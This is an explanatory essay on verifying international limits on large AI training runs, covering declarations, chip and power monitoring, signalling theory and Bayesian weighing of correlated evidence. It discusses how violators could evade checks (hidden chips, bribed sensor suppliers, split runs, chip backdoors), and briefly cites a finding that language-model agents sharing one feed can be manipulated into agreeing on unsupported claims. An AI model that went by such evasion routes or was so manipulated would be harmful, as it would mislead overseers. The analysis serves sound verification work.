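# Costly and cheap signals in verifying AI development

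## What has to be verified, and why a party's word is not enough

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to its terms. The idea came to AI policy from arms control, where governments have spent decades working out how much to believe a rival's account of its own weapons. For AI, the activity to be verified is most often the training of very large models, which requires industrial-scale equipment.

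Suppose two rival states agree to declare to each other any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. After a year, the first state reports that it owns 100,000 AI chips in three data centres, that the chips spent the year serving customers, and that no run went over the limit. The second state cannot tell from the report alone whether this is true, because a false report could contain the same claims and would be just as easy to write.

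### What the rule limits

An AI model is, roughly, a very long list of numbers (its weights) and the code that uses them. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference comes afterwards, when someone types in a question and the finished model produces an answer. Both run on AI chips, which are processors that do a great many multiplications and additions at once. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to each other. Much of what makes verification difficult is that the chips in today's big data centres can do either job, so a hall training a forbidden model may contain the same equipment as one answering customers' queries.

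Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a training limit caps the total FLOP for a whole run. Suppose the two states set their limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. If a high-end chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in real training (an illustrative figure), one chip would need close to 8,000 years to reach the limit. Thirty thousand chips would need a little over three months, and the 100,000 chips in the first state's report could do it in 29 days. The declared fleet could therefore exceed the limit, and whether the state complied depends on what the chips were doing.

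This is why proposals for verification concentrate on large fleets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale AI development as development that uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Theirs is the most detailed framework of its kind, but they published it in July 2025 as a working paper of RAND, an American policy research organisation, before formal peer review. They add that a practical threshold could be much higher, since frontier developers (those building the most capable models) were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

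Members of a research group that wants a pause on frontier training give a similar account in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They estimate that going significantly beyond OpenAI's current Astra model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. One would expect them to stress how conspicuous such a run is, since they have a proposal to defend, but they also concede that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

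Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers can increasingly split one training run across many sites, so that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips do the work of one large data centre. They expect anyone violating an agreement that bans large runs to do this.

Baker and colleagues favour counting chips because a Verifier can account for them with the least intrusion. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space. But a limit in FLOP becomes outdated as chips get faster and more plentiful and algorithms get more efficient, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while societies prepare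 defences against them.

### The Prover, the Verifier and the declaration

The Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. Baker and colleagues borrow both terms from computer security. In the two-state case, each government is both Prover and Verifier. In other settings, the Prover may be a company, and the Verifier may be a third party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is for nuclear material.

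The Prover first declares which AI chips it has and what it uses them for. This declaration has to be verified because the Prover may have reason to lie. A state that holds back while its rival does not will fall behind, and for some hazards its restraint does little to protect it. Even if it secures its own AI systems carefully, terrorists could still attack it by exploiting a rival's poorly secured ones. Each side therefore gains from the other's restraint and may gain more by secretly dropping its own, and a government that plans to do so will declare that it is complying. Scher and Thiergart assume throughout that the violator would be a state with ample money and skill, and they focus on how the United States and China could check on each other.

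A bare declaration is a cheap signal because a violator can make one that looks compliant about as easily as a compliant party can. The Verifier needs at least some costly signals, which would be much harder for a violator to fake.

Declarations are still worth having. If the first state declares 100,000 chips at three addresses, an inspector who finds chips at a fourth has shown that the declaration was false. Without the declaration, the inspector has only found another building full of computers. Refusing checks can also be informative. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a party's failure to cooperate with checks can create a presumption of guilt, and an AI agreement could make it a violation in its own right.

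A complete declaration of the kind Baker and colleagues have in mind would include model weights, training data and code. These are what a rival would most like to steal, so the Prover could not safely show everything to the Verifier. Their proposal is for the Prover to submit this material through technology that runs an agreed test on it and releases only a small answer, such as pass or fail. A list of chips and sites is less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

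Testing the Prover's public AI products is not enough either. A state could withhold a model it trained in breach of the agreement. A dishonest developer might recognise the Verifier's test questions and arrange suitable answers. Even without such deception, the Verifier could learn little from a product about how its developer trained it.

### Two claims and four ways to break them

In its report, the first state claims that the declared uses of its chips comply with the agreement and that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared compute covers both AI chips and chip uses that the declaration omits. Adapting an IAEA framework, Baker and colleagues split these two claims further into four subgoals for the Verifier.

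- Check that the chips really did the declared work. The first state would fail here if it reported four months of customer queries on 30,000 chips that were in fact training a model above the limit.
- Check that the declared work, truthfully described, follows the rules. Suppose the agreement also bars certain biological sequence data from large training runs. The first state might declare a run openly, submit the true dataset, and hope that nobody notices the forbidden sequences in it.
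- Check that the declared chips did no other large-scale work. Here the violation is a gap in the account: the report shows a third of the fleet standing idle for months, and the fleet was busy.
- Check that there are no other large collections of chips. The first state might have a secret data centre, or an unreported hall inside a known one, or chips scattered over many small sites that work together.

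If all four checks pass, it follows logically that the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. Every chip is either declared or undeclared, each piece of work on a declared chip is either in the account or missing from it, and the account is either true or false. Once undeclared chips, missing work and false accounts are ruled out, only truthfully described work remains, and the Verifier can check that against the rules.

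No check will give certain evidence, so a Verifier may have to accept 90% confidence. A Prover could also split a violation, doing half of the forbidden run in unreported hours on declared chips and half on hidden chips, so that neither half looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a safety margin. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the Verifier would look for anything above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under each of the two claims, and would halve that threshold again where a claim splits further.

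### The evidence on offer

No single kind of evidence works equally well for all of this. Satellite photographs may help to find a secret data centre, but they cannot show whether a declared one is being used for training or inference. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, as Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart describe them.

| Evidence | What the Verifier could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
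| Declarations | Which chips the Prover has and what it did with them | The Prover writes them |
| Security features in chips | A protected record of each chip's work | Current versions are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Suitable devices still need development and vetting |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Small workloads can hide in the margin of error |
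| Chip records | How many chips exist and who holds them | Smuggled chips escape them |
| Satellite images | Where large facilities stand | They do not show what the chips inside compute |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge of any of the four violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Intelligence | Secrets from human sources, intercepts and hacking | Third parties find it hard to check |

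The Prover's influence over this evidence varies widely. The Prover writes the declaration and has physical custody of the chips, cables and power lines on which the technical measurements depend, unless the Verifier can secure them. It has much less influence over a satellite or a foreign intelligence service.

Verification measures also vary in readiness. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. The measures that would reveal the most about what a chip is computing are the least developed.

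### Where things stand in late 2026

Verifying AI development became a political question in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Amodei's plan starts with giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, which he regards as the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, where he names verifying compliance as a serious challenge. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a full pause but outlined legislation to slow frontier AI development.

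He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Like the first state's report, this announcement may well be true, but a reader outside the company has only Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might be able to confirm such a claim.

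Governments have gone less far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the US and China would hold talks by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the agenda covered practices for testing advanced models, human control and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary disclosed this in a television interview, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Because the agreement is unwritten, a Verifier has very little to check.

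American companies have made more specific promises. Those that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But that accord is between companies and their own government, and Beijing would learn little from it about the United States as a whole.

Some technical work on verification is under way. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues, who describe that pilot, expect that a capable attacker could hack the current versions of those features. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers developing verification technology. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*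 (2026), Dean and Larsen proposed in November that companies disclose how they divide their computing power between research and other work, but conceded that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown.

Another approach is to change the chips so that the Verifier has less to check about how they are used. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, explains a plan to stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips suited to inference. Much of the checking would then move to the factories, although existing training chips would need monitoring until their owners retired them.

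As of early December 2026, no agreement between states to limit AI training appears to be in force. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) still finds the technical tools unready. He is a blogger who says he is no expert, so his verdict carries limited weight, but it agrees with the other evidence. He expects that if states signed a treaty to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. They would need the missing tools before the data centres could run again.

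## What makes a signal costly or cheap

Economists studied a version of the Verifier's problem long before anyone thought of limiting AI training, with hiring as their standard example. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and asking reveals little, since good and bad applicants have the same reason to praise themselves. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer could infer productivity from something else, such as an applicant's education.

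Theorists now treat hiring as one case of a signalling game, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes in general form. A sender knows a fact about itself, called its type, that a receiver does not know. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver sees it and decides what to do. In verification, the Prover is the sender, the Verifier is the receiver, and the two types are complier and violator. If the two types send different signals, the outcome is separating, and the receiver can tell which type it faces. If both send the same signal, the outcome is pooling, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type. The first state's report on its 100,000 chips is a pooling signal, because a complier and a violator would both send it.

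### Spence's two groups of applicants

In Spence's example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Anyone can get education, but an amount y costs a less productive worker y in money and effort and a more productive one only y/2. Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive, so its only use is as a signal. The employer pays 2 to applicants who have at least a threshold amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

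If the employer sets the education threshold at 1.5, a less productive applicant who studies earns 2 at a cost of 1.5. That leaves her 0.5, so she does better to skip education and take the wage of 1. A more productive applicant who studies earns 2 at a cost of 0.75, which leaves 1.25, so she studies. The employer then finds that everyone with the required education is worth 2, and has no reason to change the rule. The same happens at any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1, less productive applicants would study too, and above 2, nobody would.

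Education works as a signal only if it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer could not tell them apart, however high the cost. Sobel gives the general version, called the single-crossing condition: if a lower type would be willing to choose a higher signal over a lower one, a higher type must strictly prefer the higher signal. For verification, each extra degree of scrutiny must therefore hurt a violator more than it hurts a complier.

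A signal can also fail because everyone sends it. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone then studies, since even the less productive are left with 1.1 after the cost of studying. The employer learns nothing from the education, but any applicant who stopped studying would be worse off. A published safety policy could become just as uninformative if every AI company, careful or careless, had to have one.

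Suppose instead that education comes only in amounts of 1 or 3 units. One unit is too little to distinguish the more productive people, and three units would cost them 1.5 for a gain of 1. Verification measures can also lack a middle option. A questionnaire may be too easy for a violator, while handing over model weights and code may be more than an honest state will accept.

Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the more productive applicants with 1.05 instead of 1.45, without improving the sorting. Likewise, a Verifier gains nothing by making compliance expensive for its own sake.

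### What the violator has to pay

Spence's applicants all gain the same amount from being seen as productive. The parties to an AI agreement may gain different amounts from being seen as compliant. A violator that convinces the Verifier it is complying gets its rival's restraint and also keeps the lead from its secret training run, so it may be willing to give up more than a complier would to send the same signal.

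B is what a party gains when the Verifier believes it, and C is what it costs the party to look compliant. A signal separates a complier from a violator if C is smaller than B for the complier and larger than B for the violator. If the violator gains at least as much as the complier from being believed, both conditions can hold only when looking compliant costs the violator more. A higher cost is not sufficient, because it must also exceed the violator's gain.

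Some invented figures make this concrete. Let the Verifier's belief be worth $10 billion to a complier and $15 billion to a violator.

| Signal | Cost to a complier | Cost to a violator | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Both |
| New national AI safety institute | $5 billion | $5 billion | Both |
| A grander version of the institute | $12 billion | $12 billion | Only the violator |
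| Power meter that the Verifier seals and reads | $10 million | $20 billion | Only the complier |

The Verifier learns nothing about compliance from the $5 billion institute, because a violator can afford it just as well as an honest state can. Making the institute more expensive would be counterproductive, because at $12 billion an honest state would no longer find it worth funding, while a violator still would.

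The meter reading costs almost nothing to produce, but it is a costly signal because faking it is expensive. The $20 billion in the table is based on the assumption that a violator can get a clean reading only by building a second, hidden fleet for the forbidden run. If the violator could instead bribe a technician for $1 million, the same reading would be a cheap signal. The argument for any verification measure therefore depends on an estimate of the cheapest way around it, where the cost includes money, delay, lost computing power, the people who must keep the secret and the risk of exposure. Real signals also separate compliant parties from violators less cleanly than in this example. The likelihood ratio measures how well a signal separates them, as how much more probable an observation is if the party complies than if it violates.

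### When cheap talk is informative

Words can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. They found that the sender's reports are more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the reason with a job applicant called Sally. Her employer has a demanding job that suits someone of high ability and an undemanding one that suits someone of low ability. With high ability, Sally values the demanding job at 2 and the undemanding one at 0. With low ability, she values them at 0 and 1. She wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe what she says about her ability. Farrell and Rabin then change the value a low-ability Sally puts on the demanding job from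 0 to 2, perhaps because it pays better. Now she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A declaration of compliance has the same defect, since compliers and violators both want the Verifier to believe it. A warning can be more credible, because the sender and receiver may want the same outcome. If one state loses control of an AI system that is about to attack foreign networks, it may want its rival to block the attack, and the rival wants that too. Neither has much to gain from a false alarm. This is a reason to take seriously the warning channel on the agenda of the US–China talks, even though the messages would be cheap. However, a state that afterwards calls an attack an accident deserves less trust, because a deliberate attacker would say the same. An admission of a violation is easier to believe, since a compliant state would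 rarely gain by inventing one.

Some senders' interests conflict only partly with the receiver's, so they want to distort the truth a little. Suppose a state has up to 100,000 chips, and the Verifier considers every number equally likely. The state wants the Verifier to underestimate its chips by 10,000, so that it looks unthreatening, but by no more, so that it does not look weak. Exact figures would be useless, because the state would subtract 10,000, the Verifier would add them back, and the state would subtract more.

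A vaguer report can still be credible. If the state says only whether it has more or fewer than 70,000 chips, the Verifier will estimate 85,000 on hearing "more" and 35,000 on hearing "fewer". A state with 80,000 chips that wants an estimate of 70,000 will tell the truth, because 85,000 is closer to 70,000 than 35,000 is. This matches Crawford and Sobel's result, in which the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. If the state wanted the estimate to be 25,000 or more too low, no dividing line would make its report credible. A state hiding the 30,000 chips it would need for a forbidden run of about three months wants an estimate 30,000 too low, so the Verifier could not rely on even this vague report.

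Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk altogether is always consistent with rationality. In practice, they say, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, but a Verifier should probably not count on that when the sender is a government with a lot to gain from lying.

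### Promises and the price of breaking them

Sally describes a present fact, but parties to an agreement also make promises about the future. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, an influential paper on promises and threats between states, Fearon (1997) asked how leaders can convince other states that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that voters and other domestic audiences will punish them if they back down.

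Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that costly signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender later does. Combining these two properties gives four mechanisms. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example from CSET |
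|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can win some of the cost back | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

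Some evidence suggests that such signals persuade people. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which tied hands and sunk costs both affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. The wider evidence on whether costly signals work is mixed, according to Quek.

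These experiments measured whether an audience believed the sender, but a Verifier needs to know whether the sender is telling the truth. They also concerned resolve, which is easier to signal by spending than compliance is. A leader who is ready to fight has more use for a mobilised army than one who is bluffing, but a state that secretly breaks a training limit would probably get at least as much out of a new testing facility as a state that keeps to it. CSET's example of chip accounting looks useful for verification, mainly because a violator would have to falsify the accounts and much less because they are expensive to keep.

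Tied hands have a different weakness when the conduct is secret, because the sender is penalized only if someone finds out. The value of a promise therefore depends on the evidence that would reveal a breach. Suppose a hidden violation is worth $5 billion and exposure would cost $20 billion. The promise deters a violator only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. At 10%, the expected penalty is $2 billion, which is less than the gain from cheating.

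### Statements and traces

A company can promise not to exceed a limit next year, or state that it did not exceed the limit last year. The statement is about past conduct, so it is already true or false. Conduct also leaves traces, such as the electricity that the company's data centres used last year. Promises, statements and traces are easy to confuse, for instance when someone cites a company's published commitments as evidence of what it does.

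A party can make a promise sincerely and abandon it later when circumstances change, but a false statement about its own conduct is usually a lie from the start. Penalties can deter such lies. In Sobel's example, patients can reasonably assume that the diploma on a doctor's wall is genuine, because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties. They still cannot be sure that she is a good doctor. A state that falsely declares its chips to a rival faces no comparable penalty unless the agreement creates one and someone can show that the declaration is false.

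Traces are closer to what the political scientist Robert Jervis called indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* contrasted signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", with indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor's basic character to fake. Spence borrowed both words for the job market, where a signal is something the applicant can change, such as education, and an index is something she cannot, such as age.

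Spence also noticed that the line between signals and indices can depend on price. Someone who wants a loan could buy a house to look creditworthy, but that would cost far more than the loan is worth. Nobody does it, so a lender can treat house ownership as an index. Many of the traces a Verifier would rely on are similar. A powerful state could probably alter most of them, so their reliability depends on whether it would have to spend more than it stands to gain.

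A trace can also turn back into a statement if the Prover's own staff read the meter and email the figure to the Verifier, because a violator then only has to type a different number. If the Verifier seals the meter and its memory, the Prover can refuse to hand over the record but cannot easily change it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* identifies this case, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, as one of the two main cases in the theory of communication. Refusal then looks suspicious, since a compliant Prover would normally want the Verifier to see the record. It looks less suspicious if the record would also expose military or commercial secrets, because an honest Prover might refuse in order to protect them.

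The Verifier also cannot always answer its question from a trace. A high electricity bill may be very hard to fake, but it could come from either training a forbidden model or serving a great many customers.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking the pledge while it stood would have embarrassed the company and might have driven away staff and customers who valued its caution. But Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it, so it could escape the commitment without breaching it. The penalty for doing so was whatever criticism followed, which evidently wasn't enough to stop it. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly, so outsiders could see that they should no longer rely on the pledge. But a competitor that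 had slowed down because of the pledge would have received only notice of the change.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the main penalty for breaking it is political. A company that misses the deadline for hiring an external auditor risks bad publicity and a quarrel with the administration. Outsiders should be able to check fairly easily whether it has hired one, which makes this a better promise than many. But an auditor's fee is much the same for a careless company as for a careful one, so hiring one is weak evidence of good conduct. Most of the promise's value will depend on what the auditors can examine and whom they can tell.

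Like any pledge, Anthropic's September pledge to admit embedded evaluators was a cheap signal, but carrying it out could produce a costly one. A company with nothing to hide gives up some confidentiality, while a violator would have to hide an entire project from people who work among its staff. That probably means separate systems and a group of employees willing to keep the secret. Much still depends on the company, which could choose agreeable evaluators or gradually narrow what they see, although they would at least know if it removed them altogether.

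One could object that this undervalues reputation. AI companies depend on customers, investors and employees who read the news, so a broken promise can do them serious harm. Spence's paper supports the objection. He chose job applicants partly because they appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and he says that signalling costs take the place of reputation for them. The leading AI companies are few, prominent and constantly making claims, so they should have more reason than a job applicant to protect their reputations by being honest.

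This seems right for promises whose breach everyone can see, such as a missed deadline for hiring an auditor. It is much less convincing for hidden conduct, because a company loses its reputation only if someone discovers the breach and the audience cares. Outsiders may also misjudge how much a company minds. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about the costs of signals differently from governments. Publicizing a sacrifice also doesn't prove that the company made it. Anthropic's announced six-week training delay may have been expensive, but outsiders cannot see whether it happened.

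### Three questions for any mechanism

To judge a proposed piece of evidence, a Verifier can ask:

- Who produces the record?
- What must a violator do to make it look clean?
- What does that cost?

A Prover's AI chips may appear in both its own inventory and the manufacturer's sales records. A violator can leave chips out of its inventory, risking only that someone finds them. To keep chips out of the sales records, it would have to buy through smugglers or persuade the manufacturer's staff to falsify the records. Either would probably take more money and time and let more people into the secret. But if the manufacturer is in the violator's own country and the government can order it to change the records, they may be almost as easy to fake as the inventory.

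## How much one piece of evidence proves, and what a second adds

A manufacturer's sales records usually deserve more weight than the Prover's own inventory, because a violator would find the sales records harder to fake. A Verifier can use probability theory to calculate how much more weight they deserve, and how confident to be when several kinds of evidence agree. The figures in the worked example here are all invented to illustrate the method, and are not estimates of how well any real sensor performs.

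### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Suppose the Verifier starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the first state is violating the agreement. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of compliance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

Odds of compliance after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

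The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under compliance divided by its probability under violation. The evidence favours compliance if the ratio is above 1, favours violation if it is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if it is exactly 1. Odds of n to 1 in favour of compliance correspond to a 1/(n + 1) chance of violation.

If a compliant state always reports that it complies, and a violator does so 98% of the time, the state's own report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The report raises the odds of compliance from 9 to about 9.18. The chance of violation falls only from 10% to about 9.8%, so the Verifier learns very little. A missing report would matter much more, since under these assumptions only violators fail to send one.

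Now suppose the Verifier installs a sealed power sensor. It has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so a compliant state gets a clean reading 98% of the time and a violator gets one 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean reading is 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. A clean reading therefore raises the odds of compliance from 9 to 44.1, so the chance of violation is about 2.2%.

Almost all of that improvement depends on the miss rate. If the sensor never gave a false alarm, the answer would still be about 2.2%, but if it missed only 10% of violators, the answer would be about 1.1%. The cost of evasion affects the miss rate, which is low when only a few violators can afford to fake a clean reading. If a cheaper way to fake one turns up, the miss rate rises and every clean reading becomes weaker evidence.

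### Three sensors that fail separately

If three sensors all give clean readings, the Verifier can multiply their likelihood ratios to get about 118 (4.9 × 4.9 × 4.9). The odds of compliance become roughly 1,059 to 1, and the chance of violation falls to about 0.09%, even though each sensor misses one violator in five.

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors are conditionally independent. Among violators, getting past one sensor must not make getting past another more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among compliant parties. Independence is required only within each group. Across both groups, clean readings tend to occur together because compliant states produce them, and the Verifier hopes to see that agreement.

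### Three sensors with a shared failure

Suppose that 10% of violators bribe the firm that makes all three sensors, and that all three then read clean for them whatever their chips are doing. Each sensor still misses 20% of violators overall, but half of those misses now come from the bribe. The other half come from the sensor's own errors, which cause it to miss one in nine of the 90% of violators who have not bribed the firm.

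The chance that all three sensors miss a violator is therefore

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

A compliant state gets three clean readings with probability 0.98³, or 0.941. The likelihood ratio is 0.941/0.101, or about 9.3, down from 118. The odds of compliance become 84 to 1, so the chance of violation is about 1.2%. That is not much lower than the 2.2% from one sensor, and about thirteen times what the Verifier would calculate if it assumed the sensors were independent.

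Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each has the same 20% miss rate in both cases.

| Clean sensors | Chance of violation if independent | Chance of violation with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 1.27% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.18% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1.19% |

How much a second sensor adds depends on how often it misses a violator who has already fooled the first. If the sensors are independent, the second misses 20% of such violators, as before. With the shared failure it misses 56%, because many of the violators who got past the first sensor did so through the bribe. The second clean reading then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. The third has a ratio of 1.08, so the third sensor is nearly as uninformative as the state's own report.

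The fourth clean reading raises the chance of violation very slightly, and after ten it is back up to 1.34%. Sensors that nobody has tampered with sometimes give false alarms, so a long run without one begins to suggest tampering.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in police line-ups. They assumed, based partly on experiments, that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95%, after three unanimous witnesses. If no line-up were biased, three unanimous witnesses would raise it to about 98%. They point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found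 guilty. Under their model, the rule seems to have had a sound statistical basis.

Their example from cryptography gives the general limit. Some security systems need to know whether a number is prime, and they use a randomised test that catches a non-prime at least three times in four. After k rounds, the chance of missing one is at most 1/4ᵏ, which soon becomes tiny. But a stray memory error could make the program pass every number. If that happens with probability p, the total miss rate is

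(1 − p)/4ᵏ + p

The chance of missing a violator can never fall below p, however many times the test runs. In the sensor example p is 10%, so adding more sensors from the same firm cannot bring that chance below 10%.

### More copies or a different stream

A weaker check can add more than another good sensor if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the Verifier has three clean readings from the compromised supplier's sensors and also runs a whistleblower programme. The programme misses 60% of violators and falsely reports about 2% of compliant states, but bribing the sensor supplier does not silence the state's own engineers. If nobody comes forward, the likelihood ratio in favour of compliance is 0.98/0.60, about 1.6, and the chance of violation falls from 1.2% to about 0.7%. A fourth sensor from the same supplier would not have lowered that chance, even with a miss rate of only 20%.

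Copies of a sensor guard against breakdowns and average out random noise, and in the table the second sensor still lowered the chance of violation from 2.2% to 1.27%. After that, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failure, so the Verifier would do better to spend its money on a different evidence stream.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each capable in principle of checking compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use external devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence). The external devices infer from outside what the chips are doing, so unlike the security features, they don't depend on the Prover's own chips behaving as designed.

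But some of the six share weaknesses. Network taps and physical sensors both need a secure computer cluster to analyse their data, so if they shared one, an attacker who compromised it could defeat both. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources all become less useful if the violator confines the secret to a few loyal people, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge as a general problem for this kind of evidence. The number of independent assurances may therefore be closer to three than to six.

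Some dependence helps the Verifier, though. Tampering with chips takes engineers, and each of them might talk. A violator that attacks the technical evidence therefore gives the people-based checks more chances to catch it, which Baker and colleagues count among the advantages of those checks.

### Where dependence comes from

Two pieces of evidence can be dependent because they rely on the same supplier, even if nobody has been bribed. For example, an undiscovered flaw in one model of power meter affects every meter of that model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 proposal from MIRI, an American AI research institute, suggests repeating computations on several different sets of trusted hardware and software, so that a flaw in one set would show up as a disagreement with the others.

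Sensors from different makers can still depend on a common reference recording. To decide whether a power reading fits the declared work, the Verifier has to compare it with a recording of normal work of that kind. If the Prover supplied that recording and made it while running a forbidden workload, later readings of the forbidden workload may match it on every sensor, even though all the sensors are working properly.

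Hardware that the Prover controls can create the same problem. Three sensors that send their readings through one of the Prover's computers are only as trustworthy as that computer. Baker and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which the Verifier repeats some of the Prover's work on the same kind of chip to see whether the results match. If someone has built a backdoor into that kind of chip, it could compromise the check too. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, and comparing the results with a model of how the chips should behave.

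Analysts can also make evidence dependent after sensors collect it. If one analyst writes that a power trace looks harmless and the others read this before forming a view, five signatures on the final report may represent one opinion. It helps if each analyst commits to a judgement before seeing anyone else's, but that doesn't solve the problem if they all work from the same selective material. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that AI analysts who shared one feed often agreed on claims the evidence did not support, and that majority voting did not correct these errors.

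If a Verifier uses several AI models to read its evidence, their errors may share a source without the Verifier realising it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from scale. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated errors, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

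GPT-4o is an old model, but better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Pairs agreed more often when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate.

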